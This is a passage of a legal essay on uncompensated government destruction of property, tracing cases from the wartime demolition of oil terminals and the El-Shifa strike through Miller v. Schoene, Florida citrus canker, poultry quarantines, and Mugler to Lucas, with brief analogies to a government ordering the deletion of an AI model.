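Much can depend on this distinction, as it did for Standard-Vacuum's oil on the island of Cebu, some 350 miles from Manila. On 8 December 1941 the army's depot commander there told the three companies that he was taking over all their petroleum. The army used it for about four months. On 10 April 1942, with Japanese forces already in the harbour, the commander ordered the destruction of the terminals and the petroleum left in them. The Japanese began landing within hours.

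In its 1951 decision the Court of Claims held that the government had to pay for the destroyed Cebu oil, because the army had already taken it for use in December. After the Supreme Court ruled on the Manila terminals, the Court of Claims dismissed the Pandacan claims in 1953 but left the rest of its 1951 judgment in force. The court returned to the Cebu oil in *Standard-Vacuum Oil Company v. United States* (1955).

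The 1951 reasoning about Cebu is hard to fault. If the army takes over a company's oil in December, the company loses it then, and the army's destroying it in April doesn't change that. But the demolitions on Cebu and in Manila had the same purpose and happened in nearly the same circumstances. On this reasoning, the owner's right to payment depended on whether an officer with the proper authority had announced months earlier that he was taking the property over.

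The distinction between using and destroying property has some merit. If an army could use steamboats without paying, it would have little reason to hire any, so requiring payment stops the government from supplying itself at boat owners' expense. The government does not gain an asset in the same way when it blows up an oil tank. In *Armstrong*, too, Black stressed that the government had benefited directly from the suppliers' loss.

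But the army did benefit from the demolition. Vinson wrote that it deprived the enemy of "a valuable logistic weapon", and it may have been worth more to the war effort than many of the things the army paid for. Just compensation also normally depends on the value of what the owner loses, so it is odd to make the duty to pay depend on what the government gets. Douglas's argument was the stronger one. The distinction helps predict how courts will decide, but it does not explain why the oil companies should have paid for part of the defence of the Philippines.

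### Whether the terminals were lost anyway

The best argument for the government came from Chief Judge Jones, who dissented in the Court of Claims. He thought the companies had nothing left to lose by the time the army acted, because the fighting would have destroyed the terminals if the army had defended Manila, and the Japanese would have destroyed any terminals they captured intact before giving them up. Jones pointed out that practically all of Manila was destroyed when American forces retook it three years later.

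Jones had the advantage of hindsight, but even in December 1941 a buyer would have offered very little for an oil terminal in Manila. The award would have been small, but the terminals were not necessarily worthless. A speculator might have paid something for the chance that the Americans would return before the Japanese wrecked them, and the land would still be there after the war. Unlike the Supreme Court's approach, Howell's could have accounted for all this, because it let the nearness of the enemy affect the amount of compensation.

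Vinson came close to Jones's view when he wrote that the companies would have had no claim if the army had acted after the retreat. But he neither found that the terminals would have been destroyed anyway nor made that a condition of the rule. Field had not asked in *Pacific Railroad* whether the bridges would have survived if Union troops had left them alone. On a strict reading, then, the government does not have to prove that the property would have been lost anyway. In practice, relying on *Caltex* without some evidence of this would be unwise. An owner whose property would otherwise have survived can argue that this fact is important, because Vinson told courts to judge each case on its facts.

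### Buildings burned to stop yellow fever

Everyone agreed that the terminals in Manila would have been useful to the Japanese, but officials sometimes destroy property because of a danger that turns out not to exist or that nobody can confirm. Vinson cited one such case, *Juragua Iron Company, Limited, v. United States* (1909).

In July 1898, during the war with Spain, yellow fever threatened American troops in Cuba. The Juragua Iron Company, a Pennsylvania corporation, owned 66 buildings at Siboney, where its employees lived and worked. On his medical staff's advice, General Nelson Miles ordered his troops to burn them all. According to the trial court in *Juragua Iron Co. v. United States*, fever germs "were believed to be lurking" inside. The buildings were worth $23,130 and their contents $7,986, and the company claimed the full $31,116.

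The medical theory was wrong. In 1900, experiments in Cuba by an army commission under Walter Reed showed that mosquitoes spread yellow fever and that people did not catch it from contaminated bedding and clothes. The Supreme Court did not discuss this when it decided the case in 1909. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the grandfather of the justice who dissented in *Armstrong*, wrote that the Court could not go beyond the facts found at trial. Those facts cast no doubt on the officers' good faith or on the need for the fire, so he assumed that the safety of the troops had required it.

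Harlan ruled against the company mainly because Cuba belonged to Spain and was therefore enemy territory. Under the laws of war, even an American business operating there counted as an enemy with respect to its property. The company could no more invoke the Constitution for its buildings than a Spaniard living in Cuba could. Vinson left this out when he described the case in *Caltex*, which made it look like a straightforward example of necessity. The case is weak authority for destroying property inside the United States without compensation.

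In *Mitchell*, Taney described a British naval captain who pulled down the houses of traders in Nova Scotia because they were selling his sailors spirits that damaged their health. The captain's motive was as respectable as Miles's, but he was on friendly soil, and the traders recovered the value of their houses from him.

Harlan also wrote that the company would lose even if the burning had been unnecessary. An unjustified burning would be a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass, and the Court of Claims had no power to hear tort claims against the government.

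An owner can now sue for a taking even if the government's conduct was also wrongful, as long as the officials had authority to act. The Federal Circuit applied that rule in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2004), but the owner still lost.

### The pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998, bombs exploded at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The United States linked the attacks to al-Qaeda, and on 20 August President Bill Clinton ordered strikes in Afghanistan and Sudan. Cruise missiles hit the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum and largely or completely destroyed it. Clinton said the plant was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and was producing "an ingredient essential for nerve gas".

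Five months earlier, Salah Idris, a Saudi banker born in Sudan, had paid $18 million for shares in the company that owned the plant. He and the company denied any connection with al-Qaeda or chemical weapons. They said the plant supplied medicines to a poor country, and sued the United States for $50 million.

The trial court dismissed the case in 2003. According to the extract in the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. The United States of America*, the court held that the Takings Clause does not cover the destruction of "a purported enemy war-making instrumentality". The word "purported" meant that the owners would lose whether or not the plant had anything to do with weapons.

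The Federal Circuit affirmed the dismissal after rejecting several of the government's other arguments. It declined to hold that foreigners without strong ties to the United States have no protection for property abroad. It also held that the owners were suing for a taking, even though they accused President Clinton of a mistake. The owners lost because of a principle they had conceded, that the government need not pay for destroying enemy property. The judges thought it would be absurd to compensate the owner of a tank that was firing at American soldiers. The claim failed if the plant was making chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, so the owners could win only by showing that Clinton had been wrong.

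The judges refused to let them try, holding that the President's constitutional power to wage war includes deciding which property abroad belongs to the enemy. They said courts had no role in setting "even minimal standards" for how he evaluates the intelligence. This is the political question doctrine, under which judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case this early normally assumes that the owner's account of the facts is true, but that did not help Idris because the judges would not test the President's account against it. The Supreme Court declined to hear *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Co. v. United States* in 2005, and no court has decided what the plant was making.

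The Federal Circuit traced the idea of enemy property to an 1868 case about merchants whose goods were destroyed when an American warship razed Greytown, Nicaragua. The merchants were not hostile to the United States, but they had put their goods in a hostile town. The judges then read *Pacific Railroad* and *Caltex* as examples of the same doctrine. That reading of *Caltex* is strained, because the oil companies were not enemies and Manila was not enemy territory. Vinson called the terminals a potential weapon for the invader, but he never called them enemy property. He based his decision on an emergency that both sides could describe in detail, whereas the owners in *El-Shifa* lost because of an enemy-property label they could not challenge.

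### Who pays for a mistake

Taney had a sensible answer to this problem in *Mitchell*. An officer must act on the information he has. If he reasonably believes the danger is immediate, he is not a trespasser, even if the information later proves false. But a jury decides whether his belief was reasonable, and an honest but unreasonable belief does not protect him. Taney also thought the government had to pay the owner even when the officer was justified, so the public would bear the cost of a reasonable mistake.

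After *Caltex*, the finding that once protected the officer from a lawsuit under that test can also defeat the owner's claim against the government. If a court accepts a reasonable but mistaken belief as enough, the owner of harmless property bears the loss. *TrinCo* gives owners some protection by requiring the government to prove an actual emergency. The owner in *El-Shifa* had no such protection because the court would not ask whether the belief was true or even reasonable.

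The judges refused for serious reasons. A trial might have exposed intelligence sources, and commanders might have had to defend their choice of targets in court while the fighting continued. The judges also worried that Clinton might have hesitated to order the strike if he had considered the cost of compensation. That argument is not much stronger here than it was for fire chiefs, because a president about to fire missiles at a factory in a city has stronger reasons to check the intelligence than a possible $50 million bill.

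The judges thought that Congress and the President, who answer to voters, would adopt safeguards against mistakes. A foreigner who owns a factory abroad has little reason to be reassured by that, because he cannot vote in US elections. He can ask Congress to pay him voluntarily, but Best never got his money that way, even though he was a loyal citizen and both houses had voted to compensate him.

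*El-Shifa* is much less useful to a government acting at home. The judges limited their holding to property abroad that the President designates in anticipation of an imminent attack. They expressed no opinion on his power to designate property inside the United States, and they quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that Congress, rather than the President, should control the use of war powers in domestic affairs. They also suggested that the result might have been different if there had been no evidence that the President had made a determination.

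The government also cannot avoid the Takings Clause simply by sending soldiers to do what a civilian agency would have to pay for. The same opinion discusses *Seery v. United States*, in which the army turned an American citizen's estate in Austria into an officers' club. The government's lawyers argued that Austria had been enemy territory, but the State Department's official position was that it was a liberated country, and the Court of Claims held the government to that position.

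The Takings Clause protects American citizens most, friendly foreigners less, and enemy aliens not at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism*. If officials destroyed an American company's plant in Ohio because they believed it was making nerve gas, they could not rely on *El-Shifa* to keep the evidence out of court. They would have to prove the emergency or show that the law already prohibited what the plant was doing.

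## Diseased trees and healthy ones: Miller v. Schoene and later eradication programmes

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down red cedars without paying for their value. Neither of the usual reasons for paying nothing applied to the state's campaign against the trees in the 1910s and 1920s. No fire or army forced officials to act within hours, and people had always been free to grow cedars. Governments still cite the case when they destroy one person's property to protect another's.

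### Cedar rust and the Virginia statute

Cedar rust is a fungus that needs two hosts, red cedars and apple trees. On a cedar it forms galls, from marble-sized to golf-ball-sized, which are unsightly but do the tree little harm. The galls release billions of spores into the wind. Those that land on an apple tree damage its leaves and leave the fruit blotched and small, and years of infection can kill the tree. Infected apple trees release their own spores, which must reach a cedar before the two-year cycle can start again. Because the fungus can't pass from apple to apple or from cedar to cedar, removing either species from the neighbourhood stops it.

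*The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, by the economist William Fischel (2004), is the fullest history of the dispute. According to a 1919 report to Virginia's fruit growers, the rust caused 53% of the previous year's apple losses from disease. Fungicides were expensive, washed off in the rain and could injure the apple trees. After a severe outbreak in the Shenandoah Valley in 1912, the Virginia State Horticultural Society, most of whose members grew apples, drafted a law against cedars. The legislature passed an amended version in 1914.

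The act called cedars near orchards a public nuisance, but it applied only in counties or districts that adopted it. Ten local landowners could then ask the state entomologist to inspect the area. If he found rust and concluded that cedars within two miles of an orchard were the cause, he could order the owners to cut down every cedar within that distance, including those without galls. If an owner refused, the state felled the trees. The owner kept the wood, which made good fence posts, and the district's apple growers paid for the work through a special tax on orchards. An owner could also appeal to the local court. The appeal suspended the felling while a judge reviewed the order and decided "the amount of damages, if any".

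Casper Otto Miller, a doctor who lived near New Market with his mother and sister, had about 200 large cedars along his drive. The family valued the loss at $5,000 to $7,000, at least twice what an average American family earned in a year. The local court upheld the order to cut the trees and allowed the Millers $100 for removing them. Miller had voted for the statute himself as a member of the House of Delegates in 1914, when the bill passed by 88 votes to none. He had also proposed an amendment to it.

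### Stone's opinion

Courts had let states destroy diseased peach and orange trees without payment. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report, the Millers' lawyers argued that those trees were already worthless, whereas rust didn't reduce the value of a cedar at all. They also argued that the apple trees were as responsible for the rust as the cedars, and that the state was taking from one group of private owners to enrich another. They pointed out that Virginia's highest court had accepted that cedars were not nuisances at common law.

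Justice Harlan Fiske Stone rejected all this in a short opinion for a unanimous Court. Apples and cedars could not safely grow near each other, so Virginia had to decide which to protect. Stone wrote that doing nothing while the rust ruined the orchards would have been "none the less a choice". A state in that position could destroy one class of property to save another that the legislature considered more valuable to the public. He saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance at common law, or whether the legislature could make them one. That makes the case useful to governments, because it suggests that they can win without finding an old limit on the owner's title.

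Justice James McReynolds joined Stone's opinion but disagreed with its point about inaction. Fischel found the draft in the Library of Congress with a note from McReynolds in the margin, objecting that inaction is "not always equivalent to action". Stone did not change the sentence, but modern takings law largely follows McReynolds's view. An apple grower whose orchard failed because the state left the cedars standing would have no claim, for the same reason that the Oregon landowners could not sue the Forest Service for letting a natural fire burn.

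Stone explained why Virginia could prefer apple trees to cedars, but he said very little about why the cedar owners should bear the cost. If the orchards were worth far more than the cedars, the growers could have paid for the cedars and still been better off.

Later courts have treated *Miller* as a takings precedent, although Stone decided it under the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and never analysed the Takings Clause. An owner could argue that the case therefore allows a state to destroy the trees and leaves open whether it must pay, but would be unwise to rely on the due process label alone. The Millers had asked for compensation in case they could not save the trees, and they lost on both points. By 1928 the Court already treated a state's failure to pay for property it had taken as a denial of due process. That October, in *Kelleher v. French* (1928), it ruled against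 another cedar owner in a single line that cited *Miller*.

In a second note on the draft, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people had argued that destroying something does not count as taking it, and he referred Stone to opinions he had written earlier for the answer. In one of them, a Massachusetts case from 1891, officials had killed a horse because they wrongly believed it had glanders, a contagious disease. Holmes ruled for the owner and wrote that they had taken the horse "as truly as if it were seized to drag an artillery wagon". His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the emphasis in *Caltex* on the difference between destroying property and appropriating it.

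It is also hard to reconcile with Holmes's vote against the Millers. Fischel suggests that Holmes saw a difference in procedure, since the horse's owner had no chance to contest the diagnosis, while a cedar owner could argue in court that his trees were more than two miles from an orchard. But the cedar owner couldn't save a tree by proving it was free of rust, even though what mattered in the horse's case was whether the animal was diseased.

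### Why the apple growers stopped paying

The growers had originally been willing to pay for valuable cedars. Fischel compared the act with the Horticultural Society's draft, which would have charged cedar owners for the felling but still let a court award them damages. Those damages could hardly have been for ruts and stumps, because the owner was to cut the trees himself and the court would set the amount beforehand. The draft makes sense only if the growers expected to pay for trees that people valued as ornaments or windbreaks. Virginia's highest court read the act differently in 1926, ruling against the Millers on the ground that the legislature had meant to cover only the disruption and expense of the felling.

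By then the growers had changed their minds because of moral hazard, the tendency of people to behave less carefully, or more opportunistically, when somebody else will cover their losses. Most of the cedars grew wild along fences and in abandoned fields, and a farmer who wanted to plough one of those fields had to clear them anyway. If he waited, the growers would clear them for nothing and he could then claim damages. W. J. Schoene, the state entomologist, complained that the courts had awarded damages in every case but one. At the Society's meeting in December 1922, a member described a farmer who had given up his cedars for free and regretted it after a neighbour collected $25 for trees of no particular value.

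The meeting resolved by voice vote to oppose all such payments. One grower, a Mr Green, had objected that some people valued their cedars and that "taking away property without compensation" was wrong.

There is good evidence that owners exploited the system, but it is less clear that they did so on a scale that justified paying nothing. In Augusta County, officials handled 1,150 cases, and only 26 owners appealed over damages. Six of those appeals went to trial, and all six owners won something. However, a plant pathologist estimated in 1918 that damages and court proceedings made up about a third of the cost of cutting cedars under the act. The money came from the orchard tax, so the county's lawyers had little reason to resist weak claims.

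Moral hazard is a good reason to measure losses carefully. A court could award nothing for a wild cedar in a fence row and still compensate a family for an avenue of mature trees in front of its house. West Virginia's courts allowed compensation for lost property value under a nearly identical statute, and the awards were very small. Fischel takes this as support for Virginia's approach, since calculating the awards would have cost more than the awards themselves. That may be true of most wild cedars, but it isn't true of the Millers' trees, for which the family had offered to prove a loss of at least $5,000.

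Other states differed on compensation. Pennsylvania and New York paid for the lost value of the property, while Arkansas and Kansas did not. Nebraska first offered full compensation, but within two years it had stopped paying even for felling the trees.

The cedar owners also had a better claim to payment than most people whose trees the state destroys. When officials destroyed a Kansas grower's infested peach trees to protect nearby orchards, he could expect the same programme to protect his other trees later. Holmes called this sort of mutual benefit an "average reciprocity of advantage". A cedar owner who grew no apples got almost nothing in return, except a share of any prosperity the orchards brought to the county.

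### Buchanan and Samuels on who should have paid

Two American economists disagreed about the case in the early 1970s. Warren Samuels argued in 1971 that the government could not have stayed neutral, because a law protecting either the cedar owners or the apple growers would have let that group harm the other. In his view, anyone who demands compensation for the cedar owners assumes the very point in dispute, that they had a right to keep their trees whatever happened to the orchards.

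James Buchanan replied in 1972 that existing property rights were the proper starting point. Growers who wanted the cedars gone should have had to buy out the cedar owners. Where there were too many growers to organise a purchase, the state could tax their orchards to raise the money. Buchanan thought such a tax was "the only test for efficiency" that politics could offer, because if growers were willing to pay it, that would show that removing the cedars was worth the cost.

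According to Fischel, neither economist had investigated the facts of the case, and Buchanan did not realise that Virginia had taxed its orchards in this way since 1914. For some years the tax came close to what he wanted, because it paid for both the felling and the damages. After the 1926 ruling it no longer covered the value of the trees. A district could then vote to cut down cedars that were worth more to their owners than the threatened apples, and the growers would not see the mistake in their tax bill.

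After a conference session marked the argument's fiftieth anniversary, law professor F. E. Guerra-Pujol returned to it in *Buchanan v. Samuels* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Ernst's *Guerra-Pujol on Two Views of Miller v. Schoene* (2026), Samuels saw the case as being about reciprocal harms, while Buchanan saw it as being about "the sanctity of property rights."

Fischel doubts that the choice was as open as Samuels and Stone supposed. Governments had faced the same problem with other fungi and had consistently saved whichever plant was worth more. They rooted out barberry bushes to protect wheat. American states destroyed currant bushes to protect white pines, but Europeans, who valued blackcurrants more, let the fungus damage their white pines. On parts of the Great Plains, where cedars made valuable windbreaks, people sometimes cut down stray apple trees to protect the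 cedars. This makes Virginia's decision look much less arbitrary, and Fischel concludes that the Court was right.

But the relative value of apples and cedars only helps a legislature decide which to destroy. Samuels was right that Virginia had to choose, and Buchanan was also right that the choice didn't settle who should pay for it. Stone's opinion treats which trees to destroy and who should pay as a single question.

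### Healthy citrus trees in Florida

Stone described the Millers' cedars as infected, so he did not have to consider at length what the state owed for an uninfected tree. Florida's courts had to decide that question when the state tried to eradicate citrus canker, a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit. Their answer matters whenever the government destroys property as a precaution, including when it orders the deletion of an AI model that has done no harm.

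In *Department of Agriculture v. Mid-Florida Growers* (1988), the state had destroyed citrus trees that tests showed were free of canker. The Florida Supreme Court held that this was a valid use of the police power but that the state still had to pay for the trees. In 1957 the court had similarly found no case that let a state destroy, without payment, a healthy plant that was "not imminently dangerous" in order to protect a neighbour's plant of the same species. Limiting the statement to plants of the same species kept it consistent with *Miller*, though it is difficult to see why an owner's right to payment should depend on whether the neighbour grows the same kind of tree.

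The state later began felling healthy citrus trees within 1,900 feet of an infected one. In Broward County alone, it destroyed more than 100,000 healthy trees in people's gardens. It offered the owners retail gift cards and payments of $55, but more than 50,000 of them joined a class action seeking more. A jury valued their trees at $11,531,463, or at most about $115 each. After the judge subtracted some $7.2 million that the owners had already received and added interest, the state owed about $8 million.

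The state appealed to the Florida District Court of Appeal and lost in *Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. Bogorff* (2010). It had argued that trees exposed to canker were a public nuisance and worth nothing, because they would eventually catch the disease. The judges disagreed because the trees were still producing fruit and shade, and because an expert had testified that no sound study showed that a healthy tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one would necessarily develop canker. The judges also thought the state had cut the trees down to benefit the citrus industry rather than to prevent harm, and that the legislature could not turn them into a nuisance just by calling them one. They saw no need to apply the *Penn Central* factors when the government "cuts down and burns private property having value".

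Some of this reasoning is poor. Stopping a disease from spreading to commercial groves prevents harm, even if the main beneficiaries are businesses. The judges were also wrong to write that property with any value cannot be a nuisance, because a tannery that poisons a river may be very profitable. The evidence about infection is a much better ground for the decision, but a narrower one, since the appeal judges were deferring to a trial judge who had believed the owners' experts. A state with stronger scientific evidence might persuade a different judge. The right to payment in these cases came from Florida's constitution, so federal courts do not have to follow them.

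Jim Burling of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision and contrasted Florida's healthy trees with the "already infected" cedars in *Miller*. The contrast is accurate for the Millers' own trees, but the Virginia statute condemned clean cedars along with infected ones. A more convincing difference is in the facts each court accepted. In 1928 the evidence showed that cutting down all the cedars within two miles was the only practical way to save the apples. In Broward County the state failed to convince the trial judge that the healthy trees were dangerous.

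Florida's courts also separated whether the state could destroy trees from whether it had to pay for them, two questions that Stone had combined. In an earlier round of the same litigation, they had agreed that protecting the citrus industry served the public and that the state could destroy trees without waiting for a hearing. Owners couldn't prevent the destruction, but they could insist on payment afterwards. The legislature couldn't cap that payment, because the courts treated the statutory amount as a minimum.

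### Quarantined turkeys and restricted eggs

The federal government can ruin healthy property merely by quarantining it. In October 1983 a lethal strain of avian influenza broke out in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, where it killed more than 90% of infected birds. Milder cases soon appeared in Virginia, and the Department of Agriculture feared that they would turn lethal. It quarantined several counties there and banned the shipment of live poultry and eggs to other states.

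Andrew and Elizabeth Yancey had just bought 3,000 turkey hens and 295 males to produce hatching eggs for customers outside Virginia. They learned of the quarantine from a newspaper the day before it began. Their birds tested negative, but they still couldn't ship the eggs, and feeding the flock cost up to $1,800 a week. In February 1984 they gave up and sold the turkeys for meat, getting $20,887 for a flock that had been worth $91,616.

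In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit held that the quarantine was a taking of the Yanceys' flock. The judges applied the *Penn Central* factors and upheld the trial court's findings that a 77% loss was severe and that the couple could not have foreseen it. They accepted that the quarantine was a proper way to protect the public, but thought the public should therefore pay for it. The court did not hold it against the Yanceys that they had chosen to slaughter the birds themselves, because they had no better way to limit the loss.

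The Third Circuit had already reached the opposite result over the same outbreak in *Empire Kosher Poultry, Inc. v. Hallowell* (1987), where it refused to compensate a company for a quarantine of its healthy chickens. The Federal Circuit distinguished the cases because Empire's chickens were raised for meat and could still be sold for it inside the quarantine zone, while the Yanceys' breeding stock was useless there. It added that if this distinction failed, *Empire Kosher* was wrongly decided.

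The government did better in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), which the Federal Circuit decided after 17 years of litigation. In 1990 the Department of Agriculture issued emergency rules against a type of salmonella that hens can pass into their eggs. Investigators traced three outbreaks that sickened more than 400 people to three of Rose Acre's nine farms, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Uneasy over eggs*. For about two years the company could sell eggs from the affected henhouses only to plants that pasteurised them for products such as cake mix. The restriction covered about 43% of the 135 million dozen eggs the three farms produced.

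A trial judge twice found a taking, and the second time awarded about $5.4 million plus interest and costs. He thought the loss was severe because the company's profit on the eggs had fallen by 219%. The appeal judges instead looked at the price of the eggs, which had fallen by about 10%, or six cents a dozen.

Both figures describe the same loss. If costs stay the same, the percentage fall in profit is the percentage fall in price divided by the profit margin. Rose Acre's margin was about 4.8%, so a price cut of roughly 10.5% took away more than twice its profit. The Federal Circuit gave the example of a product that costs $3 to make and sells for $3.02. A rule that lowers the price by two cents destroys all the profit but less than 1% of the value, and the judges did not think that should be a taking. They were right to distrust a measure that makes any business with thin margins look devastated.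 They allowed that lost profit might be a useful measure for assets valued for their future income.

The judges also distinguished the Yanceys' case because avian influenza was then thought to pose little risk to humans, whereas contaminated eggs could kill people. Sellers of food have faced restrictions since at least 1266, when the English Parliament banned corrupt wine and unwholesome meat. The government did not have to prove that Rose Acre's eggs were a public nuisance. But the judges declined to hold that officials may seize, without paying, any food they call dangerous. Instead, they gave public health substantial weight in the *Penn Central* balance. The company's expectations still counted in its favour, because scientists had believed that salmonella got into eggs only through cracked shells.

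The size of the loss and the danger to people explain these results better than the health of the property does, since Rose Acre also claimed that its eggs and hens were healthy. A government that wipes out most of the value of harmless property to protect an industry should expect to pay, at least in the Federal Circuit. It is much more likely to pay nothing if it limits sales after an outbreak that has made people ill and the owner can still sell in another market.

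Rose Acre also argued that the Department could have tested the eggs instead of restricting whole henhouses. The judges would not consider this, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005) that a regulation's effectiveness is irrelevant to takings analysis. Alternatives do count against a necessity defence, as in *TrinCo*, so an owner can more easily argue that the government overreacted when it pleads necessity than when it defends a regulation under *Penn Central*.

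### Why governments pay for flocks they may not owe for

Congress has long authorised payment for animals that officials destroy to control disease. During the 1983 outbreak, the Department of Agriculture could pay up to the full cost of poultry infected with or exposed to the lethal virus. The Constitution probably did not require much of this payment, because a flock that is about to die is worth almost nothing.

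Payment makes farmers more likely to report disease. The farmer is usually the first to notice that birds are sick. If reporting them means losing the whole flock without compensation, he has good reason to keep quiet or sell the survivors quickly, and the disease may reach several other farms before an inspector hears of it. The Federal Circuit found that Congress saw these payments as an integral part of controlling disease and wanted them to encourage cooperation.

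A badly designed scheme can do the reverse. The Department refused the Yanceys' claim for $63,556 because their turkeys were healthy. The couple pointed out that this gave farmers in their position "a perverse incentive to allow infection of their flocks". The judges agreed that the refusal undermined the law's purpose but found no sign that Congress had meant to cover healthy birds, so the Yanceys had to rely on the Constitution. The Department had been more generous to a dairy farmer with about 900 cattle, 278 of which reacted to a tuberculosis test. When he slaughtered the whole herd, the Department treated the healthy animals as eligible for payment too.

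Paying too much creates the problem that the apple growers complained of, because a farmer who gets more for a dead flock than for a live one has little reason to keep disease out. A sensible programme would pay close to market value, cover healthy animals that it makes worthless, and refuse payment to owners who ignored the rules.

The case for voluntary payment was weaker in Virginia because nobody needed a cedar's owner to report it. Anyone could see the tree from the road, and the apple growers had good reason to look. The growers did need their neighbours' goodwill, but they could often get it by asking instead of paying. In Augusta County, the organisers visited every cedar owner to explain the disease, and very few owners appealed. The growers in Shenandoah County made no such visits, and Fischel suspects this helps explain why both cases that reached the Supreme Court came from there.

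## Outlawing a harmful use: from Mugler v. Kansas to Lucas

By 1928, when Virginia won *Miller*, the Supreme Court had for four decades let legislatures outlaw previously lawful businesses without compensating the owners. The justices borrowed the reasoning of nuisance law but let legislatures decide what counted as harm. In *Lucas* (1992), the Court ended that deference for regulations that make land worthless.

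### The brewery in Salina

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000, when brewing was legal. In November 1880 the state's voters banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and a statute put the ban into effect the following May. Mugler sold some of his old stock and went back to brewing in October 1881. The state courts convicted him twice and fined him $100 each time. Both sides in the litigation agreed that the building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for anything else.

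Other Kansas brewers had done better in *State v. Walruff* (1886). They said their Lawrence brewery was worth $50,000 for making beer and no more than $5,000 for any other use. According to Oxford University Press's *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, a casebook edition of the decision, a federal judge named Brewer held that states could not prohibit a legal business without compensating the owner.

The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Mugler's lawyer argued that a man who brews beer for himself harms nobody. Justice John Marshall Harlan replied that somebody has to decide which activities injure the public, and that this is the legislature's job. Judges could strike down a law that had "no real or substantial relation" to public health, morals or safety. But Harlan thought that everyone knew drink contributed to poverty and crime, and that Kansas could reasonably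 fear home brewing would defeat its alcohol ban.

He then rejected the claim for compensation because, in his view, people hold all property under an "implied obligation" not to use it in ways that injure the community. Kentucky had been free to ban a patented lamp oil that caught fire too easily. An Illinois village had been free to stop a fertiliser company from hauling animal waste through its streets, even though the state had chartered the company to do business there. Mugler still had his building and could sell it or use it for anything lawful, and Kansas had never promised him that its laws would stay the same.

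*Mugler* is the best authority for the view that a legislature can declare a lawful use a nuisance without paying the owner, because Harlan did not ask whether a court would have stopped the brewery before the ban. But he decided the case under the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee, ten years before the Court began requiring states to pay for the property they took. The brewery also kept a quarter of its value.

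Justice Stephen Field dissented in a companion case about a brewery owned by Ziebold and Hagelin. Under an 1885 statute, once a court found that people were making liquor illegally at a place, officers had to shut it and destroy the liquor along with any "signs, screens, bars, bottles, glasses" used in the business. Field pointed out that the law allowed people to sell such liquor for some purposes, and that bottles and glasses have many lawful uses. He wrote that if the nuisance lies in how somebody uses a building, the remedy is to stop the use and leave the building standing. Harlan answered the brewers' complaints about procedure but did not explain why officers had to destroy the glasses. Field's argument was stronger, and owners can still make it when the government could make their property safe without destroying it.

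### The brickyard and the coal mines

The loss was larger in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915). Los Angeles had banned brickmaking in part of the city where Hadacheck owned a brickyard on a bed of fine clay. In his petition, he valued the land at about $800,000 for making bricks and no more than $60,000 for housing, a loss of more than 92%. He also said his excavations had left it unfit for anything except a brickyard.

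The Court upheld the ban. It accepted that brickyards are not nuisances in themselves, but held that a city could declare them nuisances in particular neighbourhoods. Being there first did not protect Hadacheck, because otherwise the earliest businesses could stop a city from growing. He alleged that the city's real aim was to protect his competitors, but the justices found this claim too elusive to consider. They left open whether the city could have stopped him from digging up the clay and taking it elsewhere.

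In 1888 the Court had treated a ban on making margarine in much the same way, and in 1962 it upheld a town's ban on further digging at a sand and gravel pit. Neither the brickmaker nor the margarine maker had done anything people would ordinarily call wrong. An owner has little protection if judges accept a legislature's description of a business as harmful and won't examine whether a competitor pushed for the law.

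The last major victory for this approach came in *Keystone Bituminous Coal Assn. v. DeBenedictis* (1987), when mining companies challenged a Pennsylvania law. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's casebook edition of the case, the law required them to leave half the coal under public buildings, homes and cemeteries so that the ground above would not collapse. It was very similar to a Pennsylvania ban on mining coal under houses that the Court had found to be a taking in 1922.

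This time the companies lost. The Court saw the later law as protecting the public more generally, whereas the earlier one had given homeowners back a right they had sold to the coal companies. The Court also repeated the old reasoning that nobody has a right to create a nuisance, so a state that stops one "has not 'taken' anything".

The justices also disagreed over how much the companies had lost. Pennsylvania recognised a "support estate", the right to leave coal in place or remove it, as a separate interest in land. The dissenters thought the state had destroyed that interest completely. The majority counted it as one part of everything the companies owned, which made the loss partial. Whether a loss is total therefore depends on which property the judge measures it against. An AI company with several models would face the same dispute over an order to delete one of them.

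### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

In 1986 David Lucas, a property developer, paid $975,000 for two lots on a barrier island near Charleston, South Carolina. They were about 300 feet from the beach, and the owners next door had already built houses. Lucas commissioned drawings for houses on his lots. In 1988 the state passed the Beachfront Management Act, which banned habitable buildings seaward of a new line that ran inland of his lots. He could then build little except a wooden walkway or a small deck.

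The state had good reasons to restrict building. Its legislature found that building too close to the dunes sped up erosion and endangered neighbouring property. Lucas's land had been under water from 1957 to 1963, and between 1981 and 1983 the town issued 12 emergency orders for sandbags to protect the surrounding development. In September 1989 Hurricane Hugo killed 29 people in South Carolina and caused about $6 billion in damage.

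Lucas did not challenge the legislature's findings but argued that the state had to pay because the ban had destroyed all the value of his land. The trial judge agreed that the lots were "valueless" and awarded him $1,232,387.50. South Carolina's Supreme Court reversed, relying on *Mugler*. It held that a state owes nothing for preventing serious public harm, however much the owner loses.

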